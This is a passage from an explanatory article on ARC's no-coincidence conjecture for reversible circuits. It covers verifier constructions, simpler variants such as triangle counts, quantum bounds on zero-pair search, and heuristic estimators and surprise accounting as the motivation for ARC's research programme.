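The 99% figure is arbitrary. Neyman called it a lazy choice, which let him avoid specifying how the error rate should depend on other quantities while still stating a conjecture that many theoretical computer scientists think is false. He suspects that V could be right about all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. He also suspects that one could replace 99% with 1 − ε for any small ε, if the advice or the running time may grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. With a smaller ε, V can wrongly accept fewer of the circuits that merely look odd, so it has to examine odd-looking circuits more thoroughly.

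De Bona tried to derive such a strengthening from the conjecture by having the verifier check its own errors. The argument starts with a verifier V₀ that satisfies the version restricted to circuits without P. Its errors are the circuits that have a zero pair but that V₀ accepts with some advice. The set of errors is in NP because the advice and the zero pair together certify membership.

Deciding whether a circuit has a zero pair is NP-complete, so any question in NP can be translated into it. In particular, a polynomial-time algorithm f turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that has a zero pair exactly when C is one of V₀'s errors. De Bona defines a new verifier, V₁, that takes two pieces of advice and accepts C only if V₀ accepts C with the first and f(C) with the second.

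Consider what happens to each type of circuit:

- If C has P, it is not an error, so f(C) has no zero pair and also has P. V₀ accepts both circuits when it has the right advice, and so V₁ accepts C.
- If V₀ always rejects C, so does V₁.
- If C is an error of V₀, then f(C) has a zero pair. V₁ corrects the error if V₀ rejects f(C), and repeats it if V₀ accepts f(C).

V₁ is therefore never worse than V₀, but it may be no better. V₀ rejects 99% of random circuits that have a zero pair, but f(C) is not a random circuit. The translation could conceivably turn every circuit on which V₀ errs into another circuit on which V₀ errs.

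To exclude this, De Bona assumes what he calls Reduction-Regularity. The assumption covers every NP set of circuits that all have a zero pair, provided that the set contains at most 1% of random circuits with a zero pair. Each such set must have a translation f such that, when C is random and f(C) has a zero pair, f(C) falls outside the set with probability at least δ, where δ is a positive constant that is the same for all such sets. Applied to the errors of V₀, this means that V₁ corrects at least a fraction δ of them.

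One can then repeat the procedure, with a new translation for the errors that remain. After m rounds the error rate is at most

0.01 × (1 − δ)^m.

If δ = 0.1, the first round lowers the bound from 1% to 0.9%. Lowering it to 0.01% takes 44 rounds, because 0.9^m must be at most 0.01. If the translated circuits behaved like random ones, δ would be 0.99 and one round would be enough. For the original version of the conjecture, the limit is slightly below 100%, because V still has to accept the random circuits that have P.

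The rounds increase the running time. If translating a circuit of size s takes about s^γ steps, the translated circuit can have size s^γ, and V₀ has to read it. Each round then multiplies the exponent in the running time by γ. With γ = 2, the exponent after 44 rounds is about 18 trillion times the original one. This is still polynomial time, since the exponent does not depend on the circuit, but no computer could run the algorithm. The number of rounds grows with log(1/ε), so the exponent grows as a power of 1/ε. De Bona describes the bound on running time as exponential in 1/ε.

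Even these figures assume γ stays the same from round to round, which De Bona acknowledges might be a strong assumption. The assumption would fail with the textbook method of translation, which encodes a verifier's whole computation in the new circuit, so that a slower verifier gives a bigger circuit. The exponent would then roughly square in each round, going from 2 to 4, 16 and 256.

#### Is the assumption plausible?

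De Bona considers Reduction-Regularity quite reasonable, but he also gives a reason to doubt it. All of V₀'s errors have some structure that V₀ detects, and the translation might preserve it. He suggests that translating in two stages, first into a satisfiability problem and then into a circuit, would probably remove this structure.

However, the second stage can add structure. In ARC's construction, the block y passes through unchanged and has no effect on the other bits, so every circuit C′ has n idle bits. The 1/e example suggested that V₀ should accept all circuits of that type. If it does, it accepts every translated circuit, V₁ repeats all of V₀'s errors and δ is zero. This does not refute Reduction-Regularity, which requires only that some translation works. But such a translation would have to produce circuits that look ordinary often enough for V₀ to reject a sizable fraction of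 them, and no one has described one.

ARC's researchers were not persuaded of the assumption either, and Hilton wrote that he did not see why it should be true. He still found the strengthened conjecture plausible, since the running time may grow exponentially in 1/ε, and said that deriving it without the extra assumption would not much lower his confidence in the principle. The derivation would be a stronger argument against the conjecture if ARC's researchers disbelieved the result.

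A more efficient version of the argument would come closer to that. De Bona told them that under a stronger form of Reduction-Regularity, and with a fixed γ, the running time might grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). Neyman replied that this would prove too much. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so once ε is smaller than the probability of drawing any single one, a verifier with error rate ε makes no errors. At n = 10, an ε below 2^(−26,070) is small enough. With δ = 0.1, reaching it would take about 171,000 rounds, and in general the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than n³. A verifier whose running time was proportional to that number would run in polynomial time and never be wrong, which would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP.

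Neyman doubted that anyone could prove such an equivalence so easily. De Bona conceded that assuming a fixed γ was quite optimistic, and that the running time could again be exponential in 1/ε if the translations slowed sharply enough from round to round.

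## Simpler versions, and checkers that succeed without explaining anything

The conjecture has an odd form, with reversible gates, 3n wires, and a condition on zeros in both the input and the output. ARC's researchers arrived at it after trying several simpler kinds of coincidence. One led to a principle that was true but uninteresting, and the others were too easy to check or were not really coincidences.

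### Counting triangles

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. In this version there are three groups of n vertices, and edges can only join vertices in different groups, so there are 3n² possible edges. In a random graph, each possible edge is present with probability p, independently of the others, and ARC sets p at around 1/√n. A triangle is three vertices, one from each group, with all three edges present.

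There are n³ ways to choose one vertex from each group, and each choice forms a triangle with probability p³. With p = 1/√n, the average number of triangles is n^1.5. The variance is about 4n^1.5, and most of it comes from pairs of triangles that share an edge, so the standard deviation is about 2n^0.75. When n = 10,000, a random graph has about 3 million edges and a million triangles, give or take a few thousand.

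ARC calls a count outrageous if it is at least of order n^(1.75+ε) for some positive ε. A count of that order is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the average. If triangle counts followed a normal distribution, the probability of such an excess would be e raised to a negative power of order n^(2+2ε). There are only 2^(3n²) possible graphs, so for large n chance should not produce even one with that many triangles. The same comparison makes property P outrageous once n reaches 17.

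But graphs like this do exist. For example, when n = 10,000, we can choose 250 vertices in each group and add every possible edge between them. This takes fewer than 187,500 extra edges, about 6% of the total, and creates 15.6 million triangles, which is more than n^1.75 (10 million).

ARC's researchers proved a no-coincidence principle for this setting. For every ε > 0 there is a verifier that reads the list of edges and an advice string, runs in linear time, and meets two conditions:

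- For every graph with an outrageous number of triangles, if n is large enough, the verifier accepts with some advice whose length is proportional to the number of edges.
- For a random graph, the probability that any advice makes the verifier accept tends to zero as n grows.

The time limit has to be linear because a polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles itself. It could take each edge between the first two groups and check every neighbour that the edge's second vertex has in the third group. In a random graph with n = 10,000, this takes about 100 million checks. A linear-time verifier can take only a fixed number of steps for each of the 3 million edges.

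#### Why the principle holds

ARC published only a hint of the proof, but standard facts about matrices are enough to complete it. Let A be an n × n table with a row for each vertex in the first group and a column for each vertex in the second, containing a 1 where there is an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Let B do the same for the second and third groups, and C for the third and first. The entries of the matrix product ABC count three-step walks from the first group through the second and third and back to the first. The diagonal entries count the walks that return to the vertex where they started, so their sum, called the trace, is the number of triangles.

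Subtracting p from every entry of A, B and C leaves tables of deviations from the average. For each table, every vertex in the two groups gets a weight, with the squares of the weights in each group adding up to 1. Multiplying each deviation by the weights of its two vertices and adding up the results gives a total. The table's spectral norm is the largest total any choice of weights can produce, and it is large if edges bunch together somewhere. In a random graph it is about 2n^0.25, or 20 when n = 10,000.

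If a graph has a normal number of edges, its number of triangles can't be much more than n^1.5 times the largest of the three spectral norms. A graph with n^(1.75+ε) triangles must therefore have either an abnormal number of edges, which the verifier can count, or a spectral norm well above 2n^0.25. If the spectral norm is large, the advice is a list of vertex weights, and the verifier can calculate their total in one pass over the edges. For the graph with the added block, equal weights on the 250 chosen vertices in each group, and zero elsewhere, give a total of about 248. No weights give a total close to that in a typical random graph, so misleading advice can't make the verifier accept one.

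These weights explain the excess, since they show where the edges are concentrated. But every outrageous count has the same kind of explanation, and the advice is hardly needed because a randomized algorithm could find suitable weights by starting with random ones and refining them over a fixed number of passes. ARC's researchers found the result relatively uninteresting because graphs of this type were not a rich enough domain.

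#### Polygons and permanents

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with any fixed number of sides, k. The graph has k groups of n vertices arranged in a cycle, with edges only between neighbouring groups, so it has kn² possible edges. The number of polygons that visit each group once is the trace of a product of k matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring groups. ARC gave its hint in this form.

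They also proved a version for permanents. To calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers, you choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products over all possible choices. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, and the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. As *permanents much more than you wanted to know* explains, the only difference in general is that the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. A computer can calculate determinants in polynomial time, but permanents are #P-hard, which means calculating them is at least as hard as counting the certificates for any problem in NP.

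Permanents are hard to calculate, but they did not produce coincidences that are hard to explain, so ARC concluded that they were not rich enough either. Calculating a number exactly can be much harder than explaining why it is unusually large. ARC then moved on to circuits, which can express far more kinds of structure.

### Circuits that always output 1

ARC's first version for circuits used ordinary Boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. A random function does this with probability 2^(−2^n), since it has 2^n inputs and outputs 1 on each with probability 1/2. The verifier had to meet the same conditions as in the final conjecture.

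However, random circuits with irreversible gates don't behave like random functions. The Alignment Research Center notes that under some of the most natural ways to sample them, such as stacking many layers of random gates, most circuits give the same output on every input. Irreversible gates can erase differences between inputs, and once two inputs produce identical values in one layer, they produce identical values in every later layer. In a deep enough circuit, no differences are left.

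If the gates treat 0 and 1 alike, about half of these constant circuits always output 1. No verifier can accept all of those and still reject 99% of random circuits, so the conjecture would be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. Requiring the verifier to reject only 99% of the circuits without the property would avoid the contradiction, but always outputting 1 would still be too common to count as a coincidence.

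The conjecture would be trivial even if a better way of sampling circuits made them behave like random functions. The verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if it outputs 1 every time. A circuit that always outputs 1 would pass, and a random one would pass with probability 1/128, or about 0.8%. This verifier would meet both conditions without examining the circuit's gates. Its success would show only that a random circuit is easy to rule out, because it outputs 0 on about half of its inputs.

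### Circuits that never output all zeros

ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the coincidence is that no input produces all zeros. For a random function, each of the 2^(2n) inputs gives all zeros with probability 2^(−n), so the chance that none does is about e^(−2^n), as it is for property P.

Sampling no longer works, because violations are now rare. If n = 40, a random function sends only about one input in a trillion to all zeros, so a verifier that tried only a few inputs would accept nearly every circuit.

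But the circuits still have irreversible gates, so deep ones still tend to give the same output on every input. Unless that output is all zeros, such a circuit never outputs all zeros. The supposed coincidence would therefore be normal among deep random circuits.

Reversible gates solve this problem because they never map two inputs to the same output. But a reversible circuit produces every possible output exactly once, including all zeros, so the property can't be that the circuit never outputs all zeros. ARC instead fixed the last n of the 3n input bits at 0 and looked only at the last n output bits, which gives a function from 2n bits to n bits. A circuit has property P if this function never outputs all zeros. This is the same coincidence as before, but it is much more plausible that random circuits of this kind behave like random functions.

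### Searching for zero pairs

A verifier could still succeed on reversible circuits without explaining anything if a fast algorithm could find zero pairs. The verifier would ignore the advice, search for a zero pair and accept only if it found none. A circuit with P has no zero pairs, so the verifier would always accept it. If the search succeeded on 99% of random circuits, the verifier would reject those, and the conjecture would be true.

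The verifier could use any fast test that rejects 99% of random circuits and never rejects a circuit with P, even if the test doesn't find a pair. For example, it could estimate the number of zero pairs with a margin of error small enough to exclude zero.

ARC's researchers say that a clever sampling method might trivialize the conjecture in this way, and that they would then want to revise it. They also say the conjecture is weaker than what they believe, because a verifier could satisfy it using advice that can't naturally be read as a description of the circuit's structure. If the conjecture is resolved for an uninteresting reason, they expect it to be proved rather than refuted. A proof based on fast search would be uninteresting in this sense, and would not be evidence for Gowers's principle.

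The obvious way to find a zero pair is to try inputs that end in n zeros. In a random permutation, each such input belongs to a zero pair with probability 2^(−n), so finding one takes about 2^n attempts on average. Running the circuit backwards from outputs that end in n zeros has the same chance of success. When n = 100, either method would take about 10^30 attempts, which is too many to be practical.

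#### Double-sided zero search

Cryptographers have studied almost the same problem for a different purpose. It comes from research on SHA-3, an international standard for hash functions, which turn data of any length into short fingerprints. SHA-3 repeatedly applies a public permutation that anyone can run in either direction. Unruh (2021), in *Compressed Permutation Oracles (And the Collision-Resistance of Sponge/SHA3)*, tried to prove that even a quantum computer could not easily find two inputs with the same fingerprint, but the proof contained an error. Unruh (2023), in *Towards compressed permutation oracles*, then presented a much simpler problem that still could not be solved with existing methods.

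This problem, double-sided zero search, is to find a zero pair in a random permutation of 2n-bit strings. An algorithm can learn about the permutation only by querying it or its inverse, which means submitting a string and receiving the result. Unruh conjectured that no quantum algorithm can succeed with polynomially many queries, and estimated that about 2^(n/2) are necessary.

This kind of question is easy for ordinary algorithms. We can imagine choosing each output of the permutation at random only when the algorithm queries it, so each query has only a tiny chance of revealing a zero pair. This argument fails for a quantum algorithm, which can query a combination of all the inputs at once. It still can't read off all the answers, but Grover's algorithm can find one marked item among N in about √N queries. For Unruh's problem that is about 2^(n/2) queries, so his estimate meant that no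 quantum algorithm does better than Grover's.

Carolan and Poremba (2024) proved him right in *Quantum One-Wayness of the Single-Round Sponge with Invertible Permutations*. They showed that an algorithm making T queries succeeds with probability at most 50(T + 1)²/2^n.

Their proof starts from a plain search problem in which K of the 2^n strings of n bits are marked. ARC's satisfiability construction, without the idle block, turns this into a permutation of 2n-bit strings that flips every bit of the second half unless the first half is marked. The permutation has K zero pairs, one for each marked string, so finding a zero pair means finding a marked string. Querying the inverse doesn't help because the permutation is its own inverse.

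The resulting permutations are hard to search but far from random, so Carolan and Poremba scramble each one by applying a random permutation before it and another after it. Both random permutations map strings that end in n zeros to strings that end in n zeros, so the number of zero pairs stays the same. The scrambled permutation is uniformly random among all permutations with K zero pairs. Anyone who finds a zero pair in it can undo the scrambling and recover a marked string. Typical permutations are therefore as hard to search as the specially built ones.

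*Permutation Superposition Oracles for Quantum Query Lower Bounds* (Majenz, Malavolta and Walter, 2024) independently proves a weaker bound that grows with the cube of the number of queries. This bound is still enough to prove Unruh's conjecture, and it applies to strings of any length with any number of zeros at the end.

#### From 2n bits to 3n

ARC's circuits act on 3n bits, where a random permutation has 2^n zero pairs on average. On 2n bits the average would be one, and about 37% of random permutations would have none, so a verifier that searches for zero pairs would fail however good its search was. On 3n bits almost all random permutations have zero pairs, and the only obstacle is the difficulty of finding one.

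Having more zero pairs does not make the search any easier, because the number of places to look grows by the same factor, 2^n. The proportion of allowed inputs that form a zero pair is 2^(−n) in both cases. Cojocaru, Hhan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Lifting for Invertible Permutations and Ideal Ciphers*, proved a bound for any required relation between an input and its output. In ARC's setting, it limits the success probability after q queries to

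8(8q + 1)² / 2^n.

For n = 100, this bound means that even a quantum algorithm would need at least about 50 trillion queries to have a 99% chance of success. ARC's verifier is an ordinary algorithm, so it would need far more. So no verifier can successfully search a random permutation with polynomially many queries. *Compressed Permutation Oracles* (2025) constructs a general tool of the kind Unruh had wanted and recovers the 2n-bit bound, apart from an extra error term.

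### What a verifier can learn from the gates

These theorems are about truly random permutations, while the verifier's task concerns random circuits. If random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, even to an observer who can run them backwards, then a fast search by queries alone will almost always fail on them too. A fast algorithm that usually found zero pairs in random circuits, but almost never in random permutations, would tell the two apart, since anyone can confirm a zero pair by running the circuit once.

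The bigger gap is that the verifier receives the circuit's gates, while the query bounds treat the permutation as a black box and pseudorandomness is defined only by inputs and outputs. So neither rules out a method that finds zero pairs by analysing the gates.

Reading a circuit, rather than only running it, can make a zero pair much easier to find. In ARC's satisfiability construction, let A output 1 only when its n input bits match a fixed password. The resulting reversible circuit has a zero pair only when its first n bits are the password. Someone who could only run the circuit would need around 2^n attempts to find one, or about 2^(n/2) queries with a quantum computer. But the simplest way to build A is to negate the bits that should be 0 and then combine all n bits with AND gates. Anyone who looks at that circuit can read the password from the positions of the NOT gates.

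Nobody has found a comparable giveaway in the gates of random circuits. Cryptographers face a similar uncertainty when they analyse a public function as if it were a random black box. Unruh calls this a very good heuristic in practice, but notes that it can fail, because some contrived schemes are secure with a random function and insecure with any real one. Cojocaru and colleagues also describe most of the known failures as contrived, though they mention a recent exception.

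That record gives some reason to doubt that reading the gates would help much, but it applies only partly to ARC's circuits. The heuristic assumes that designers have chosen the best available permutation, and they discard designs found to have a weakness. ARC's circuits are drawn at random, so no one has weeded out a weakness that most of them might share.

No one can currently prove that zero pairs are hard to find in visible circuits, because doing so would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a zero pair in every circuit that has one, and the search-based verifier would work perfectly.

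## What a short explanation could be, and why heuristic-argument research needs one

A verifier that searched for zero pairs might satisfy the conjecture, but it would not explain why any circuit has P. ARC would prefer a verifier whose advice works as an argument. It models such arguments on the informal reasoning that mathematicians use to estimate quantities they cannot calculate. Much of that reasoning depends on a rule that Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence.

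### The presumption of independence

The rule applies when we know the averages of two quantities, X and Y, but nothing about how one relates to the other. The default estimate for the average of their product is then the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Anyone who finds a connection between X and Y can overturn the estimate.

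Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are a standard example. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. The two events are not quite independent. For instance, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

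The same reasoning gives the same first estimate for how often x and x + 1 are both prime, but here it fails completely. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

Some connections are much harder to spot. Christiano and colleagues estimate how often two positive cubes add up to another cube. Presuming independence, they expect about three solutions of a³ + b³ = c³ with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many overall, but there are none. An algebraic identity gives the first hint of why. It turns any solution into a larger one, so solutions would not occur independently. More careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

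The original estimate of 1 allowed for the risk that solutions might, by chance, not turn up, so it was not a claim of certainty. It did not allow for the risk that someone had overlooked a connection.

### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues proposed to formalize this reasoning with a heuristic estimator, an efficient algorithm that takes a formal expression for a quantity and any number of heuristic arguments, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. With no arguments, it returns a default guess.

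ARC illustrates the idea with a sum of twenty digits. Before anyone has calculated the digits, the estimator treats each as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so its default estimate is 90. An argument that calculates the first digit as 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A second argument, which calculates the next digit as 4, lowers it back to 90. Given arguments for all twenty digits, the estimator returns the exact sum.

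*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) uses the same kind of example to introduce a consistency requirement. Suppose the estimator has been given only the first argument and has to estimate what its output will be once it is also given the second. It should answer 90.5, its current estimate, because any reason to expect a higher output later would already be a reason to raise the current estimate.

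The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. It should return the right answer for constants, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates for the terms. Irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate should not be negative. The estimator should also presume independence unless an argument gives a reason to expect a connection. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

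### A circuit worked by hand

A small circuit shows how arguments can change an estimate. It has six gates and three inputs, a, b and c. The problem is to find the probability that it outputs 1 on random inputs. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1.

The simplest estimator works through the gates in order and treats the two inputs to each gate as independent. For example, if E = a OR b, then E is 0 only when a and b are both 0. This has probability 1/4, so the estimate for E is 3/4.

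| Gate | Estimated probability of 1 | True probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| D = a XOR c | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| E = a OR b | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| F = b OR c | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| G = D AND E | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| H = D AND F | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output = G XOR H | 30/64 (47%) | 2/8 (25%) |

These figures match an example in Christiano and colleagues' paper. The estimates are correct up to the last gate. There, the estimator calculates the probability that G and H differ as 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, which would be right if they were independent, but they share the input D.

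An argument can include this observation. When D is 0, G and H are both 0, so the circuit outputs 0. When D is 1, G equals E and H equals F, so the circuit outputs 1 if E and F differ. Assuming E and F are independent, they differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/8. D is 1 with probability 1/2, so the new estimate is 3/16, or about 19%, which is much closer to the true 25%.

A second argument could start from the fact that E and F share the input b. If b is 1, both equal 1. If b is 0, E equals a and F equals c. So E and F differ only when b is 0 and a differs from c, which has probability 1/4. Multiplying by the 1/2 for D gives 1/8, or 12.5%. This argument is as correct as the first, but it makes the estimate worse.

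The remaining error comes from counting one condition twice, because D = 1 means exactly that a differs from c. If a third argument includes this fact, the estimate becomes 1/4, which is correct because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when D is 1 and b is 0.

With only three inputs, it would have been quicker to try all eight cases. A circuit with 60 wires and 8,000 gates has too many cases to try and too many relationships among its gates to track, since there are about 32 million pairs of gates alone. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an argument could be a list of the relationships worth tracking. For circuits that add and multiply numbers, their estimator calculates the correlations on the list and treats all the others as zero. Their method, cumulant propagation, extends this to relationships among larger groups of gates.

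Treating the correlations an argument leaves out as zero can give impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and an argument says that X and Y have correlation 0.9, as do Y and Z, but leaves out the correlation between X and Z. If the estimator sets that to 0, its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but a square cannot be negative. A better guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues can make such repairs for pairs of variables, but for larger groups they knew of no method that avoids exponential time.

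### How heuristic arguments differ from proofs

Like a heuristic estimator, a proof verifier takes a claim and an argument, but it follows different rules. The conjecture's verifier V has some features of each.

| | Proof verifier | Heuristic estimator | Verifier V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A statement and a proof | A quantity and a set of arguments | A circuit and an advice string |
| Output | Proved, refuted or undecided | A number | Accept or reject |
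| What it checks | Whether each step follows from the rules | What connections the arguments reveal, and how these change the estimate | Whether the advice reveals structure that could give the circuit P |
| Effect of further arguments | None, once there is a valid proof | They can raise or lower the estimate | None, once V accepts one string |
| Errors allowed | None | Estimates can be wrong, and valid arguments can make them worse | V can accept circuits without P, but at most 1% of random circuits |

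The main difference between V and an estimator is that V receives only arguments for P, while an estimator can also receive arguments against it. Suppose an estimator has raised its probability for P because n of the wires are idle. If someone then exhibits a zero pair, the estimate drops to zero. V would accept the same circuit because of the idle wires, and would still accept it after someone found a zero pair.

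Someone can also manipulate an estimator by choosing which arguments to show it. Consider a sum of 1,000 terms, each of which is +1 or −1 with no evident pattern. The default estimate is 0. Someone who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 500, even though each argument is a correct calculation. Christiano and colleagues think this is a serious problem only for badly behaved quantities.

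Zero pairs are less vulnerable to this trick. At n = 20 the default estimate is about a million zero pairs, and someone would have to present about a million inputs that do not form a pair to lower it by one.

Proofs avoid these problems, but ARC thinks proof is too strict a standard. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small neural network. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof. Shorter proofs used the network's structure but gave looser bounds, because they had to allow for the worst possible interactions between its parts. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that approximates these interactions instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer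 to the true accuracy.

### Measuring how much an explanation explains

Unless we penalize length, a list of a circuit's outputs on every input would count as a perfect explanation. ARC does this with surprise accounting, which measures explanations in bits. The total surprise is the number of bits in the explanation that had to "work out" for no apparent reason, plus the surprise that remains given the explanation.

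ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs and 15 AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. It outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output counts as one bit of surprise, or 256 bits in total.

An explanation could start with the final gate, an OR, which outputs 1 on three quarters of random inputs. Specifying this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits unexplained, for a total of about 107 bits. The rest of the circuit consists of two halves, one of which is the exact negation of the other. Describing this pattern takes another 15 bits for the positions of the NOT gates and 7 for the types of the other gates. The final OR therefore combines a value with its own negation, which always gives 1. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits.

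There is good reason to think no better explanation exists. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and then set 23 binary features to make the other half its negation. The explanation takes exactly as many bits as the selection that went into the circuit.

These totals depend on the baseline, meaning what we would have considered normal. Counting the OR gate as one bit assumes that AND and OR were the only options and were equally likely. ARC's researchers have not found a general way to choose a baseline.

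### Compression as a test for structure

The conjecture uses random circuits as its baseline, which suggests a simple definition of structure. A circuit has structure if some program can describe it in fewer bits than a random circuit needs. The following verifier, V, illustrates this idea, though ARC did not propose it. V treats its advice as a computer program, runs it for a fixed polynomial number of steps, and accepts if the program prints the circuit's description exactly and is at least 8 bits shorter than that description.

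This V rejects more than 99% of random circuits, and we can prove this by counting programs. Suppose a description takes L bits and all 2^L descriptions are equally likely. The program can have at most L − 8 bits, so there are only 2^(L−7) − 1 possible programs. Each prints at most one description, so V accepts fewer than 1 in 128 random circuits, or 0.78%. Requiring a saving of only 7 bits would not be enough, because the same count would then allow up to 1 in 64.

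The description must not waste space. In ARC's distribution, choosing a gate takes about 15.3 bits. If the description used 16 bits per gate, a program could compress the description and save about 5,600 bits at n = 20, so every circuit would pass. For the same reason, L has to be the exact logarithm of the number of possible descriptions, without rounding up.

V must also accept every circuit with P. If n is below some fixed limit, V can try every input. If a circuit lacks the n² layers of n gates that ARC specifies, V can accept it outright, because the random draw never produces such a circuit. The remaining circuits are large and have the standard shape, and V can accept those that have P through some of the known mechanisms. For example, if every gate on the last wire either keeps or flips its bit regardless of the other inputs, a program can use the fact that only 1 gate in 35 does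 this to save about 5 bits per layer, or 2,050 bits at n = 20, minus the length of its fixed instructions.

For the illustration to satisfy the conjecture, every other large circuit with P would also need a fast program at least 8 bits shorter than its description. A slow program can be that short. It could go through all possible descriptions in order, test each circuit for P by trying every input, and print the kth circuit that passes. It has to specify only n and k. The theorems on pairwise independence imply, for circuits very similar to ARC's, that at most about one in 2^n has P. So k takes about n fewer bits than the full description, which for large n more than offsets the length of the instructions. But at n = 20 the program might have to go through 2^231,247 descriptions. Nobody has shown that a fast program can always save even a small fraction of those n bits.

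Passing the test would not explain much either. If a circuit's second layer is a copy of its first, a short program can exploit the repetition, and V accepts. The repetition shows that the circuit is unusual, but it may have nothing to do with P.

#### ARC's own ideas about compression

ARC is looking for a form of compression that does more than this. In a 2026 overview, Michael Winer of ARC wrote that its best guess is that "certain types of compression" are the best way to communicate structure. He starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, however long the program takes to run. Any strange property lowers this length, for the reason the slow program illustrates.

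Kolmogorov complexity alone does not separate structure from noise, since a random string has high complexity but no structure. Winer therefore also considers a string's sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. The set captures the string's structure, and whatever else distinguishes the string from the other members looks random.

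Circuits with n idle wires show why this would help an estimator. Such a circuit is very unusual among all circuits, but it may be typical of circuits with n idle wires, about 37% of which have P. Once the advice has identified the right set, the estimator can again treat the circuit as a random member of it.

The limit on running time still matters, as Winer illustrates with AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, with no human training data. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the network, but only by repeating the training. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

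ARC's researchers have also identified a case in which compressing a network's weights would miss structure that affects its behavior. Suppose the network begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights, and what it does next depends on the result. The result might be very simple, such as a hundred zeros in a row, even though the weights look random. A fast program could omit a few bits of the weights and recover them by trying every possibility, but it probably couldn't save close to 100 bits this way. It would be better to compress the function's output.

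Winer acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. He says that good toy examples would be a big win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Why the research programme needs the conjecture

An estimator that starts from a default estimate can be accurate about every circuit only if, whenever the default is badly wrong, some argument would correct it. For a circuit with P at n = 20, the default estimate is about a million zero pairs, but there are none. If no argument of manageable length shows why, the estimator will never get close to the right answer.

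Christiano and colleagues call an estimator sound if further arguments can always bring the probability of a true statement back above some fixed level, even after opponents have presented arguments that make the statement look nearly impossible. They sum this up as "everything happens for a reason". An estimator can also be sound for bad reasons, for example by always siding with whoever argued last, so they care about soundness only in estimators that are otherwise reasonable.

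For a single circuit this requirement is too weak, because trying every input is always a possible argument. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that the length of the explanation plus the remaining surprise should be less than the length of the statement, give or take a constant and the length of any opposing arguments. At n = 20, specifying a circuit takes about 231,000 bits, while the default surprise at its having P is about 1.5 million bits. A list of the circuit's outputs on every relevant input is far too long to qualify.

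An efficient estimator with two properties would prove the conjecture. First, for every large circuit with P, some set of arguments of polynomial length raises the estimated probability of P above 2^(−L), where L is again the length of the circuit's description. Second, for 99% of random circuits, no arguments can do this. V could then treat its advice as a set of arguments, run the estimator on them, and accept if the estimate is above 2^(−L). So if the conjecture is false, every efficient estimator either remains badly wrong about some circuits with P or lets arguments raise its estimate above 2^(−L) for too many random circuits.

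The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes finding a suitable verifier V as a step toward formalizing heuristic arguments. Such a verifier would not necessarily be enough to formalize them, because it might rely on a trick that is useless for properties other than P, and ARC wants to estimate many other quantities.

Dmitry Vaintrob's change of mind shows how much the programme depends on this link. During his three months at ARC, he came to think that its researchers were trying to merge two unrelated things, logical deduction and statistical guesswork. He thought it was an accident that the argument about twin primes uses both. DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, he pointed out, but this does not mean there is a grand theory combining their subjects. At ARC he had also heard of the no-coincidence principle, but he did not see why it mattered. A later conversation with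 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped him see the connection.

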